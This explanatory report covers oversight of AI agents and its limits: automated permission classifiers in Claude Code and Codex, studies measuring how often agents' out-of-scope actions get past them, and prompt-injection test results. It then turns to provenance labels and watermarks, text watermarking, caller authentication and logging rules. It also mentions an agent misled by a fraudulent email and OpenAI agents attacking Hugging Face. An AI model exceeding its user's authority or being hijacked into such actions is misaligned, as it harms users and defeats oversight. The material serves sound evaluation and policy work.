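Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains how the check works. Edits inside the project folder and actions that only read files go ahead automatically. For most other actions, the classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. It doesn't see the agent's explanations, so they can't influence its decision. A quick first pass flags suspicious actions, and a slower second pass reconsiders them.

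The second pass reduced the share of harmless actions blocked by the check from 8.5 to 0.4 percent, but it raised the share of dangerous actions that got through from 6.6 to 17 percent. The figures for dangerous actions come from only 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far, so the true miss rate could be from about 9 to 30 percent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented to it. Anthropic called auto mode "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review" on high-stakes infrastructure.

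*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), an independent study of this weakness, gave Claude Code 128 tasks with deliberately vague limits, such as cancelling old computing jobs when some belonged to other people. Auto mode let through 81.0 percent of the actions that exceeded the user's authority. Many of these were file edits, which didn't go through the classifier, but the classifier also missed 70.3 percent of the unauthorized actions it did check. Ji and colleagues say their result isn't comparable with Anthropic's 17 percent, because they chose tasks at the edge of what the user had authorized.

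*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested three products on the same tasks in November. The automated reviewers approved 54 percent of out-of-scope actions in Claude Code, 93 percent in OpenAI's Codex and 80 percent in Qwen Code. More powerful models did not reliably help. The main problem was missing information, since 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions broke limits that did not appear in the request or any earlier output.

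Yang and colleagues then added a sentence stating the limits of each request, for example that the agent could delete only the user's own files. When the reviewers judged the same actions again, they approved 8 to 26 percent of the out-of-scope ones and also blocked fewer legitimate ones. When the agents repeated the tasks with the limits stated, they proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs. Yang and colleagues wrote the added sentences to be complete and correct, but users' own instructions often won't be.

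These results suggest why the blind test favored the automated check so strongly. Tired people can miss a clearly dangerous command through inattention, but an automated check doesn't get tired. Judging an ambiguous command requires knowing what the user meant, which the check may be unable to determine without asking the user. None of these studies compared people with automated reviewers on the same ambiguous programming tasks, so the 89 to 13.6 result can't be extended to such tasks.

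Evidence on prompt injection, in which text in a file or web page hijacks an agent, is also mixed. In a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of 720 attempts succeeded against its newest models in auto mode. *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* (Crosley, 2026) says that later in August a security researcher reported attacks that succeeded in three or four runs out of five. These samples are too small to give a reliable success rate, but they show that some risk remained even though every attack in the commissioned test had failed.

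### Automated review becomes the default

OpenAI released an optional automated reviewer for Codex in April 2026. Codex normally works inside a sandbox, an enclosed environment that limits which files and networks it can reach. The reviewer judges requests to go beyond it. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 Codex actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and 720 would have required a person's approval. The reviewer allowed 713 and refused 7. After four of the refusals, Codex found a safer way to continue, so it stopped for a person three times instead of 720.

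Anthropic went further on August 14 by making auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans, unless the user or an administrator had chosen another setting. According to *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), a later version extended this to every plan. On October 22 Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default the following week in most Claude apps on the individual and team plans, which would bring it to many people who don't write software.

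A default protects people who never open the settings, somewhat as an air bag protects a driver who does nothing. The change probably helps users who had turned prompts off or approved them without reading. Anthropic's engineers acknowledged that it was arguably a step backward for someone who read every command carefully.

Some decisions still go to a person:

- Claude Code returns to ordinary prompts if the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session.
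- The classifier should never approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination. A user who wants that has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.
- In Codex, requests to operate other apps on the user's computer still go directly to the user, as OpenAI's *Auto-review* notes.
- For major changes to systems that customers rely on, Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves.

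OpenAI also warns that its reviewer does not guarantee security. In OpenAI's own tests, the reviewer refused 90.3 percent of artificial cases in which an agent had gone too far. That is close to the 89 percent in Anthropic's blind test, but the two companies used different cases.

### Laws on human oversight

European law requires human oversight of some automated systems, but it does not generally require a person to approve each action. The EU AI Act obliges providers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can understand their limits, override their output and stop them. Those people must also be able to stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. When a system identifies someone remotely by their face or other physical features, two competent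 people must in most cases separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it.

Programming is not among the Act's eight listed high-risk areas, so an ordinary coding agent usually falls outside these duties, which now start in December 2027.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects. European data protection authorities advised in 2018 that human involvement counts only if the reviewer has the authority and competence to change the decision, so a token gesture is not enough.

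An employer or inspector could use Anthropic's method to check whether a reviewer is paying attention. They would mix a few cases that should be refused in with the ordinary ones and count how many the reviewer catches.

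## Content provenance: audits of labels and watermarks

A provenance mark passes through several companies before anyone can see it, and any of them can lose or ignore it, whereas an approval prompt goes straight to the person who has to answer it.

### One image from generator to viewer

Suppose someone makes a realistic picture of a flooded street with an AI image generator and posts it on social media. The generator has to mark the file with signed metadata, a watermark or both. The mark then has to survive whatever the person does to the picture before uploading it. The platform's software has to check for the mark, detect it and label the post. Finally, a viewer scrolling past has to notice the label.

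If generators mark 90 percent of such images, half of the marks survive until the platform checks, the platform labels half of the images that still have one, and viewers notice half of the labels, then the share of images with a noticed label is

0.9 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.1125, or about 11 percent

Each rate is the share of images from the previous stage that passed the next one. Improving the weaker stages would raise the total most. If every generator marked its images, the total would rise only to 12.5 percent, but raising any one of the other rates from 50 to 90 percent would bring it to about 20 percent.

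These rates are only illustrative, but researchers have now measured several of the real ones.

### What each kind of mark survives

Screenshots remove signed metadata, and so does some software that saves a smaller copy of a picture. A watermark can survive both, but heavy compression, filters or edits can defeat SynthID, Google's watermark, according to the European Broadcasting Union (EBU, 2026). SynthID's detector also failed on a photograph of a screen showing a Google AI image. In July, Reuters found that Meta's detector missed some of the company's own AI images after cropping, one of the most common edits people make before sharing a picture.

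In *Drowning in AI Slop*, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of mark by posting AI-generated files on Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube, downloading them again where they could, and checking which signals remained. Most of the original signals were gone, except those that Google's and OpenAI's verification tools could still detect. Both companies use SynthID, which OpenAI adopted in 2026.

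A platform can read a file's metadata on upload and then remove it, so the removal need not affect the label on the first post. But if someone saves the picture and posts it elsewhere, the next platform has less metadata to read. Of the four platforms, only TikTok consistently wrote its own label into the files people download.

Google's, OpenAI's, Meta's and TikTok's watermark detectors each recognize only content from certain companies' tools, so a person with a suspicious picture may have to try several. If none of them finds a watermark, the picture may still have come from an AI generator that doesn't add one.

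### How many generators mark their output

*Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content* (2025) surveyed 50 widely used AI image generators and found that 19 (38 percent) had adequate watermarking and 4 (8 percent) adequately labelled deepfakes, meaning fakes that could pass as genuine.

The best-known tools now do much better. In September 2026 Rijsbosch and colleagues asked ten popular generators for a "hyperrealistic" image and video of a person walking down a street, and obtained 17 files because not every tool made both. Fifteen, or 88 percent, carried a machine-readable signal. The other two came from Luma, which added only a visible logo.

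The two results are compatible, because a list of 50 generators includes many smaller ones. For ordinary users of leading products, 90 percent is a fair estimate of the first rate in the example. It is too high for people who want to deceive, since they can choose a generator that does not mark its output.

### Tests that post AI content and count the labels

The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025) reported that only one app told users the video wasn't real. Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, ran a larger test in October 2025 on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. Google and Meta regularly failed to label content from their own generators. TikTok labelled only the AI videos made with its own tool.

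Indicator repeated the exercise in March 2026 with files from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools and found that labeling depended on the generator, the platform and even the device used for the upload. Rijsbosch and colleagues posted their 17 files from an empty account on September 21, 2026, and checked for labels 24 hours later. They posted only the eight videos to YouTube.

| Date of test | Platforms | AI posts | Share labelled |
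|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok, YouTube | 516 | 33% overall; best platform 55% |
| March 2026 | The same five | More than 200 files | LinkedIn and Pinterest 67%, YouTube about 50%, TikTok about a third, Instagram 14% |
| September 2026 | Instagram, TikTok, X, YouTube | 59 | 61% overall; Instagram 82%, YouTube 63%, TikTok 59%, X 41% |

The tests used different mixes of generators, so the rise from 33 to 61 percent does not reliably measure progress. Instagram probably did improve, though. In March it labelled 15 of 105 AI images. In September it labelled all five files from Google, Meta and OpenAI, the companies whose tools Indicator had used. At its March rate of 14 percent, it would label all five by chance less than once in 10,000 tries.

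Results for a single generator can also get worse. In March, YouTube labelled every image and video from OpenAI's models, according to IPTC (2026), the news industry's technical standards body. In September, it missed the one OpenAI video that Rijsbosch and colleagues posted. One video is too few to show a general decline, but it shows that a platform's earlier success with a generator doesn't guarantee later success.

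Missing marks explain few of the labelling failures. Excluding the two Luma files, platforms labelled 34 of 52 uploads (65 percent), even though free tools could detect a signal in every file. X labelled nothing from Adobe or from CapCut, a video editor owned by TikTok's parent company, and TikTok labelled neither of OpenAI's files.

### Posts already in circulation

Upload tests use fresh files that nobody has tried to disguise. To see what reaches ordinary users, Rijsbosch and colleagues also collected 10,722 recent posts from the four platforms in August 2026. They searched for words linked to public risks, such as "flood", "war" and "trump", and for AI-related terms such as "deepfake" and "genai". Three researchers then examined 500 randomly chosen posts for signs of AI generation or manipulation.

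The audit found 43 deepfakes among the 400 posts from the risk-related searches, and 14 of them (33 percent) had a platform label. With only 43 deepfakes, the rate for similar posts could be anywhere from about 20 to 47 percent. The median deepfake in the whole sample had 160,000 views.

That labelling rate is about half the rate in the upload test. People who want a fake to pass as real may remove its marks or use a generator that adds none, and others repost copies that have already lost their marks. Some of the posts were also older than the platforms' current detection systems.

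The researchers may have missed the most convincing fakes, because they counted a post as AI-generated only if they could see clear signs. Five posts carried an AI label even though the researchers could not identify them as AI. The labelling rate is therefore uncertain too, and it is hard to say whether it is too high or too low.

At these rates, the absence of a label is only weak evidence that a post is real. About 11 percent of the 400 posts were deepfakes. In the full collection, 9 percent of posts from the same searches had a label. At that rate, about 364 of the 400 would have no label. Twenty-nine of those were deepfakes, so seeing no label lowers the chance that a post is a deepfake only from about 11 percent to about 8 percent.

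Earlier audits found similar gaps. AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* reported in 2025 that 23 percent of AI posts in Instagram's top search results had a label, though it found only 13 AI posts there. On TikTok, creators often put the disclosure in a long list of hashtags, where few viewers would see it.

### From a label to a noticed label

A platform can apply a label without making it easy to see. TikTok and X show all their labels on the post itself, while Instagram and YouTube put some of theirs in the post's description, which takes one or two clicks to open. The last column of the table is the labelling rate in the upload test multiplied by the share of labels that were directly visible in the larger collection.

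| Platform | AI uploads labelled | Labels visible without a click | AI uploads with a visible label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 82% | 60% | 49% |
| TikTok | 59% | 100% | 59% |
| X | 41% | 100% | 41% |
| YouTube | 63% | 82% | 51% |

These figures replace the first three rates in the opening example, which together gave 22.5 percent. If viewers notice half of the visible labels, the final share is between 21 and 29 percent, about twice the 11 percent in that example. For deepfakes like the 43 in the feeds, the share would be at most 16 percent.

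The estimate of one half is still a guess, because none of these audits measured how many viewers notice a label. According to an unofficial copy of a Meta page, users saw labels on more than 360 million pieces of Facebook content over 29 days in October 2024, and interacted with the label on nearly 6 million of them. That is less than 2 percent, but people can notice a label without clicking on it. The page's breakdown by content type also adds up to more than its total, so its figures may be unreliable.

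A platform that relies on marks alone will rarely mislabel a photograph, but one that also uses a classifier to catch unmarked AI content will sometimes label human-made work as AI. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026), a study of platforms' rules, found only two platforms, Pinterest and Vimeo, that let people appeal such labels. YouTube lets creators remove labels that come from its new internal detection system, but not those based on more reliable signals. This lets creators correct mistakes, but dishonest creators can also use it to remove correct labels.

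### Credentials on real photographs

Content Credentials can also support a claim that a photograph is genuine, if the camera signs it. Photographers and newspapers have a reason to protect these credentials because they want people to see them, whereas someone passing off an AI picture as real has a reason to remove the mark that identifies it as AI output.

Even so, almost no news photographs reach readers with credentials. IPTC's *About Metawatch* describes a project that samples pictures from a curated list of major news publishers and checks what information is left in the files. IPTC's *C2PA content credentials* reports that 15 of the 6,845 images in the project's July 1, 2026 crawl had credentials, or 0.22 percent, up from 0.09 percent in May.

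The details are less encouraging than the total. OpenAI had signed six of the 15 images, so those were AI output. Four came from IPTC's own website. No camera maker had signed any, although some of the three images signed by Adobe's tools may have begun as photographs. Thirteen of the credentials were valid. One had an expired certificate, and one no longer matched its image because the file had been altered after signing. This typically happens when a delivery network compresses images to make pages load faster.

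The crawl measures what reaches readers. A newspaper could use cameras that sign their pictures and still deliver unsigned ones if its website strips the data. The technology can preserve credentials from camera to viewer. Kaptur reports that at an IPTC meeting in Toronto, the Canadian broadcaster CBC/Radio-Canada and the EBU showed a video that kept its credentials from a Sony camera through editing and publication to a player where viewers could check them.

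A credential is also only as reliable as the device that signs it. Wikipedia's *Content Credentials* describes a flaw, discovered in 2025, that let people combine a fake image with a real photograph in Nikon's Z6 III camera and still get a valid signature. Nikon revoked the certificates, which stops people from trusting the forgeries but also removes the proof from genuine pictures signed with them.

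### The new rules in Europe, California and China

Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires makers of generative AI ("providers") to mark all output in a machine-readable form. Its mandate for users ("deployers") is narrower and requires them to disclose visibly that a deepfake they make is artificial. The Act defines a deepfake as AI-made or altered images, audio or video that resemble existing people, objects, places or events and would falsely seem authentic. In guidelines from July 2026, the European Commission interprets "existing" broadly to include things that could plausibly exist, so a realistic flood on an invented street can qualify, though a dragon generally does not.

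The law requires visible labels on much less than all AI-generated or modified content, though EBU described it as requiring labels on all of it. The visible-label requirement also exempts people acting in a purely personal capacity, which may include many who post deepfakes on social media.

The duties began on August 2, 2026, but companies had until December 2 to start marking the output of systems already on the market. Breaking the rule can cost a company up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). A voluntary code of practice describes how companies can comply and includes a standard set of icons for labels.

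Article 50 does not require platforms to read the marks. Another EU law, the Digital Services Act, covers that step. It requires platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to reduce "systemic risks", such as threats to elections. The Act lists prominent labels on deepfakes as one possible measure but does not require them, so platforms' rules vary. Instagram requires creators to label realistic AI video and audio but not images, and X has no such requirement.

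California's AI Transparency Act also took effect on August 2. It requires generators with at least 1 million monthly users to offer the public a free detection tool. Under an amendment passed in 2025, large platforms will have to show users the provenance data they find, and may not knowingly strip it, starting in January 2027. Starting in 2028, camera makers will have to offer credentials as an option on new cameras.

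Since September 2025, China has required AI generators to add both visible labels and hidden metadata to their output, and platforms to check the metadata. A platform labels a post as AI-generated if it finds the metadata, as possibly AI-generated if only the user says so, and as suspected AI-generated if its software detects other traces.

Early compliance with the detector rules was patchy. In August, Indicator and the human rights organization WITNESS looked at 13 companies with enough users to fall under California's law and found no dedicated public detector at seven of them. Only one of the existing detectors correctly identified every image from its own company's generator. In Europe, 82 companies had signed the section of the code that commits them to build a detector. These results come from the first weeks of the law, and the EU's grace period for marking older systems had not yet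 ended.

### Marking AI-written text

Text is harder to watermark than images because it has nothing like pixels, which software can change invisibly. A language model writes by repeatedly choosing the next word, or part of a word, from a list of candidates with different probabilities. In one common design, a secret key determines which half of the candidates is favored at each step, and the software makes the model more likely to choose from that half. A detector with the key counts how many favored words a text contains.

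A 200-word text without a watermark should contain about 100 favored words. Fewer than one in 10,000 such texts would contain 130 or more by chance, so a count that high is strong evidence of a watermark. In a 20-word message, the same proportion (13 or more favored words) would occur by chance about 13 percent of the time, too often to serve as proof. Paraphrasing the text also weakens the signal.

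When the new duties took effect, Anthropic set out how it would mark text from its model Claude. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reports that some people objected that watermarks make AI writing worse, and that experts rejected this claim. The objection has some basis, because the simplest designs nudge the model toward certain words, and a strong nudge can lead it to choose a less suitable one. Developers can weaken the nudge, but detection then requires longer texts. Other designs use a key only to settle choices that the model would otherwise make at random, which leaves the average probability of each word unchanged. Where only one continuation is right, as in a date or many lines of code, these designs don't alter the text and so leave no watermark to detect.

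Outsiders can't easily settle the argument for a particular product. *AI Watermarking* (2026), a comparison of policy and technology, notes that Google and Meta have published papers and code for their watermarks, but that it is unclear how closely these match the systems in use.

### Caller authentication, a provenance system with a longer record

American phone companies have had to sign calls since June 30, 2021, so their system is one of the few mandated provenance schemes with several years of results. The system, STIR/SHAKEN, is meant to counter scammers, who often display a false number, such as that of the victim's bank. It resembles Content Credentials. The company that puts a call onto the network attaches a signed record with the caller's number and a grade. An A means the company vouches for both the customer and the customer's right to the number, while B and C mean the company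 knows less. The company that delivers the call checks the signature and can use the result to block the call or warn the recipient.

Every company along a call's route has to pass the signature on, and old equipment often can't. Cloud Communications Alliance's *Non-IP Networks and STIR/SHAKEN* explains that phone networks that don't use internet technology strip the signature, much as a website strips metadata from a photograph. *Spoofing Against Spoofing* (2023) cites statistics from the system's early years showing that companies signed nearly 70 percent of outgoing internet calls, but only 15 to 24 percent of calls arrived with a valid signature. If both figures describe similar traffic, two-thirds to four-fifths of the signatures were lost or invalid on arrival.

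More calls now arrive signed, although progress has not been steady. TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026) reported that 54.8 percent of calls reaching hundreds of phone companies were signed, the highest share the firm had recorded. Eleven months earlier, TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from September 2025* (2025) reported 38.0 percent, the lowest in 18 months. TransNexus sells call-signing software, and its customers are not a random sample of phone companies.

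Any effect on fraud is hard to find. Altwlkany, Merćep and colleagues (2026), in *Robocalls*, report that Americans received an average of 2.56 billion automated scam and marketing calls a month in 2025, the most since 2019. People reported losing $1.1 billion to phone fraud that year. Altwlkany and colleagues conclude that the system has "frankly, not been effective". Nobody knows how much fraud there would have been without it, because the rule applied across the country and left no comparison group. Still, call volumes would not be at a six-year high if the system had largely solved the problem.

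The grades in the signatures are somewhat informative. In August 2026, unwanted automated calls made up 1.6 percent of calls graded A, 3.8 percent of those graded B and 7.8 percent of those graded C. However, a phone company grades its own customers' calls and earns money from carrying them. The ten companies with the highest share of unwanted automated calls in their signed traffic gave an A to 71 percent of the calls they signed, so a scammer with a willing phone company can get a top grade. A credential on a picture also depends on the signer's honesty.

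The Federal Communications Commission, the American telecoms regulator, blames the weakest companies in the chain. Its *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026) proposes stricter conditions for an A grade, closer checks on the companies from which a provider accepts calls, and a ban on accepting unsigned calls that arrive over internet technology. The ban would change the incentives most, because if a company failed to sign its customers' calls, they would not go through. No platform rejects all unmarked pictures, and doing so would exclude nearly all genuine photographs.

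Provenance marks for AI content have an advantage over signed phone calls because fewer companies need to handle them. In April 2026 the FCC's database listed 10,872 phone companies, whereas a handful of platforms show people most of the pictures they see on social media. If those platforms read and kept the marks reliably, most of the chain would work. But a regulator oversees all phone companies, while anyone can run a freely available image generator at home and remove the code that adds the mark.

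### What labels do to belief

Viewers may notice a label without changing what they think. Rijsbosch and colleagues review experiments with mixed results. Several found that labels help people recognize AI content and can counter misinformation. Others found that labels also lower belief in true claims accompanied by an AI picture. This is a problem because a label about origin doesn't indicate accuracy. For example, a charity's accurate flood warning may lose credibility because its illustration is AI-generated.

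A video can also influence people who know it is fake. Clark and Lewandowsky, whose experiments the review includes, warned people before showing them a deepfake of someone confessing to wrongdoing. The video still affected judgments of guilt, even among people who believed the warning.

Incomplete labelling can also mislead viewers, who may assume that anything without a label is genuine. Pennycook, Bear, Collins and Rand tested this with news headlines in *The Implied Truth Effect* (2020). Without any labels, participants were willing to share 29.8 percent of false headlines. When some false headlines carried a warning, participants were willing to share 16.1 percent of those, but 36.2 percent of the false headlines without one.

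If w is the share of fakes with a label, willingness to share fakes overall is

w × 16.1 + (1 − w) × 36.2

This equals the original 29.8 percent when w is about 32 percent. If a smaller share were labelled, the added trust in unlabelled fakes would outweigh the benefit of the labels. In the audit of deepfakes on social media, 33 percent were labelled, which is very close to the break-even point.

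The comparison is rough. The headlines carried a warning that they were false, whereas an AI label describes only how the content was made, so both effects may be weaker. Viewers may also infer less from a missing label when labels are rare. Still, the calculation shows that labelling a third of AI content may not give a third of the benefit of labelling all of it.

Marking genuine content may help with this. For another group, Pennycook and colleagues also stamped some true headlines as verified. Participants in that group were willing to share 26.9 percent of the false headlines without a stamp, less than when there were no labels. Presumably, a missing stamp no longer suggested that a story had passed a check. Camera credentials could do the same for photographs. Kaptur describes a study of about 2,000 news consumers in three countries in which provenance information on news pictures increased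 trust in both the picture and its source. But viewers can't learn to be wary of pictures without credentials until most genuine ones have them.

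## Logging requirements: earlier recorders and the AI rules so far

People see a provenance label when they look at a picture, but they usually read an event log only after something has gone wrong. By then, it is too late to change what the system recorded or how long the operator kept it.

### A sample log for one agent task

Suppose a clerk asks an AI agent to pay a supplier's €480 invoice. A fraudster has emailed the company, posing as the supplier, to say that the supplier has a new bank account. The agent finds the email, uses the new account number and sends the money to the fraudster. A useful log might look like this:

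| Time | Event | Details in the log |
|---|---|---|
| 10:02:11 | Task starts | Clerk's user ID, the request, model version, permissions in force |
| 10:02:19 | Agent opens invoice | File name and fingerprint, amount, account ending 2051 |
| 10:02:31 | Agent opens email | Sender's address, message giving account ending 7714 |
| 10:02:40 | Agent proposes payment | €480 to account ending 7714 |
| 10:02:42 | Software asks for approval | Exact words on the screen: "Pay €480 to Lind Supplies?" |
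| 10:02:45 | Clerk approves | User ID, three seconds after the prompt appeared |
| 10:02:46 | Bank accepts payment | Confirmation number |

An investigator can see that the false account number came from the email, and that the prompt named the supplier but left out the account number. Even a careful clerk could not have noticed the change. A log with only the request, the approval and the payment would have made this look like the clerk's mistake.

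*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that current AI logs often leave out what people saw and did. The logs typically cover inputs, outputs, times, model versions, errors and the agent's use of other software. Investigators need the missing information because many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or a lack of real oversight.

### Keeping, protecting and reading a log

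A company that keeps its own log could delete or alter an embarrassing line. A hash chain makes such changes detectable. The software computes a fingerprint for each entry from its contents and the previous entry's fingerprint. If someone changes the email entry in the sample log, its fingerprint no longer matches, and neither do the fingerprints of the entries after it. A company that controls the whole file could recompute them all, so an outsider needs to hold a copy of a recent fingerprint. *Halo-record* (Zorz, 2026) describes an open-source tool of this kind that lets an AI agent's vendor run the log but not edit it, and lets the customer verify it. However, a hash chain can't reveal an event that the software never recorded.

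An outsider can read the log only if the company grants access or a law requires it, and the outsider must also understand the format. OpenAI agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) draws on about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work and more than 70,000 messages and files. METR, the research organisation behind that investigation, thinks a full inquiry into such an incident could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

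### What the AI Act requires

The European Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk AI systems to be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The recorded events must help people identify risks and major changes to the system, monitor it after it goes on sale, and oversee its operation.

The law lists what must be logged for only one kind of system, remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a police database. Those logs must include at least when each use started and ended, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result.

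activeMind.legal's *Article 19* gives the storage rule for providers, and the European Commission's *Article 26* gives the rule for deployers:

| Who | Duty | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | Build in automatic logging | Lifetime of the system |
| Provider | Keep logs under its control | At least six months |
| Deployer | Keep logs under its control | At least six months |
| Deployer | Monitor the system, report risks and serious incidents, cooperate with authorities | While using the system |

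Six months is the minimum time for keeping logs. The period must suit the system's purpose, and other laws, especially on data protection, can change it. Still, a company that keeps hiring logs for only six months may have no logs left to show an applicant who was rejected in January and first suspects discrimination in August.

None of the three articles requires a hash chain or similar protection, or gives the applicant a right to read the log. The employer must tell applicants that it uses the system and must cooperate with the authorities. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the text of the Digital Omnibus, also lets the EU's AI Office order companies under its supervision to give it access to their AI systems and retain relevant data. These companies include those that build a system on their own general-purpose model.

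The postponed logging duties start on December 2, 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring tools, and on August 2, 2028 for high-risk AI in regulated products. Systems on the market before the date that applies to them are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030.

The exemption may last a long time. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), an article by the Spanish law firm Cuatrecasas, a provider that sells even one unit of a model before the deadline can keep selling the same design afterward. A company could therefore launch a hiring tool in November 2027 and sell it for years without meeting the logging rules. New safety equipment also took years to spread through the cars on the road, but new cars had to meet the current standard. Software changes more often than cars,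 so the exemption may end sooner in practice, depending on which updates count as significant.

### Technical standards and American state laws

The delayed technical standards will largely determine what companies record. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) explains that an international standard supplies the technical basis and a European one connects it to the AI Act. Neither standard was final in June 2026.

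Voting on the international draft, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), ran from November 2025 to February 2026. According to *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by the German engineering association VDE, the draft covers routine operation, automated checks and human interventions. When something fails, the log should record the error, any retries, whether the system notified the user, and how it recovered. The draft also calls for rules on who may read, write or delete logs. It doesn't impose a fixed format, which makes it easier to adopt, but an inspector may have to learn a new layout for each product.

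The European draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), went out for comments in May. It has sections on storage, log protection and privacy, and requires providers to keep reassessing which events to log. Reassessment matters for AI agents because a new version may be able to take actions that the original log was not designed to record.

American states have set longer retention periods, but for different records:

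- California has required employers to keep automated-decision data for at least four years since October 2025, according to the California Civil Rights Council's *Civil Rights Council Secures Approval for Regulations to Protect Against Employment Discrimination* (2025).
- Colorado's law on automated decisions in areas such as jobs, housing and loans takes effect in January 2027. The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) notes that developers and deployers must keep records that demonstrate compliance for at least three years.
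- New York will require developers of the most powerful AI models to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, also from January 2027. If they redact a published safety document, they must keep the full version for five years. DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) warns that the federal government may challenge this law.

California's rule is the most useful to a rejected applicant because it covers data about the decision itself. A company could probably comply with the other two rules without keeping a line-by-line log like the one above.

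### Flight recorders

American regulators first required flight recorders in the early 1940s, but no suitable device was available. They postponed the deadline three times and dropped the rule in 1944. A second rule, in 1947, lasted only a year for the same reason. By 1957 the technology was ready, and from July 1958 large airliners flying above 25,000 feet had to record their altitude, airspeed, heading, vertical acceleration and the time.

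Recording pilots' voices was more controversial. David Warren, an Australian government scientist, proposed a cockpit voice recorder in 1954 while helping to investigate crashes of the Comet, the first jet airliner. Aviation officials saw no immediate use for it, and the pilots' union objected that it would spy on crews. British officials were more encouraging, but Australia acted only after an airliner crashed into the sea near Mackay in 1960, killing 29 people. The inquiry could not determine the cause and recommended recorders, which Australia then made compulsory.

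The United States required voice recorders on large jets and other turbine airliners from July 1966, twelve years after Warren's proposal. Pilots got protections in return. The recorder kept only the last 30 minutes, pilots could erase the tape after a safe landing, and the aviation regulator could not use the recording to penalise them. Congress later barred crash investigators from releasing the audio, though they may publish relevant parts of a transcript.

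The bargain has not extended to cockpit video. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American crashes, recommended it in 2000, but pilots' unions opposed it. More than two decades later, airliners still did not have to record video in the cockpit.

Flight recorders are hard to falsify because crews can't edit them, but investigators still lose some recordings. When a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines jet in January 2024, nobody switched off the voice recorder in time, and its two-hour loop recorded over the event. The NTSB had lost cockpit audio this way in at least ten investigations since 2018. Congress responded in 2024 by ordering a move to 25-hour recorders. Equipment can also fail. In December 2024, both recorders on a Jeju Air jet stopped about four minutes before it crashed in South Korea.

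Since 2005, international rules have required operators of large airliners to analyse data from ordinary flights, not only from crashes, to spot problems such as approaches that are too fast.

### Tachographs in trucks

A tachograph records a truck's speed and its driver's hours of work and rest, so inspectors can detect illegally long shifts. In 1970 the European Community made tachographs mandatory, with deadlines later in the decade. British drivers and their unions called the device "the spy in the cab", and the British government left its use voluntary.

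The Commission took Britain to the European Court of Justice. Britain argued that compulsory tachographs would provoke strikes and could damage the whole economy. The court rejected this argument in February 1979, ruling that a government could not ignore a law because an industry disliked it. The ruling settled the dispute, rather than a crash or an agreement with the unions, and Britain phased in the requirement by the end of 1981, eleven years after the European rule.

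Tachographs are much easier to cheat than flight recorders, and drivers have a stronger motive, because extra hours bring in money. A magnet on the gearbox sensor can make a moving truck appear parked. A driver can also use a colleague's card, so one long shift looks like two short ones. Newer models add satellite positioning and let police read some data from the roadside without stopping the truck. Nobody has a reliable figure for how many records are false, because inspectors tend to stop suspicious trucks and miss the best forgeries.

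European law also requires transport companies to keep the records for at least a year and governments to check at least 3 percent of drivers' working days. The AI Act's logging articles set no minimum for checks.

American truckers resisted electronic logs for similar reasons. In 2011 a federal appeals court struck down an earlier rule because regulators had not ensured that it would keep companies from using the devices to harass drivers. Congress ordered a new rule in 2012, and it took effect in December 2017. It bans such harassment and limits location data to a precision of about one mile during work and ten miles during personal use of the truck.

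Recorded violations of the limits on working hours fell by about half once inspectors began full enforcement in 2018. But the economists Alex Scott, Andrew Balthrop and Jason Miller found no fall in crashes. Drivers for small companies also committed more unsafe driving violations, such as speeding, perhaps because they could no longer hide extra hours and tried to cover the same distance in less time. Some drivers continued to falsify their logs, which was the second most common driver violation in American roadside inspections in 2024, according to the Commercial Vehicle Safety Alliance, an association of inspectors and industry representatives.

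### Event data recorders in cars

Since the 1990s many cars have had event data recorders, which save a few seconds of data around a crash, including speed, braking and whether the driver's seat belt was buckled. They cost carmakers little because the computer that triggers the air bags already measures most of this.

Privacy groups objected that insurers, police and opposing lawyers could use the data against drivers, many of whom did not know their cars had recorders. NHTSA adopted a compromise in 2006. It left installation voluntary, but any recorder had to store a standard set of data, and carmakers had to make sure people could buy a tool to read it.

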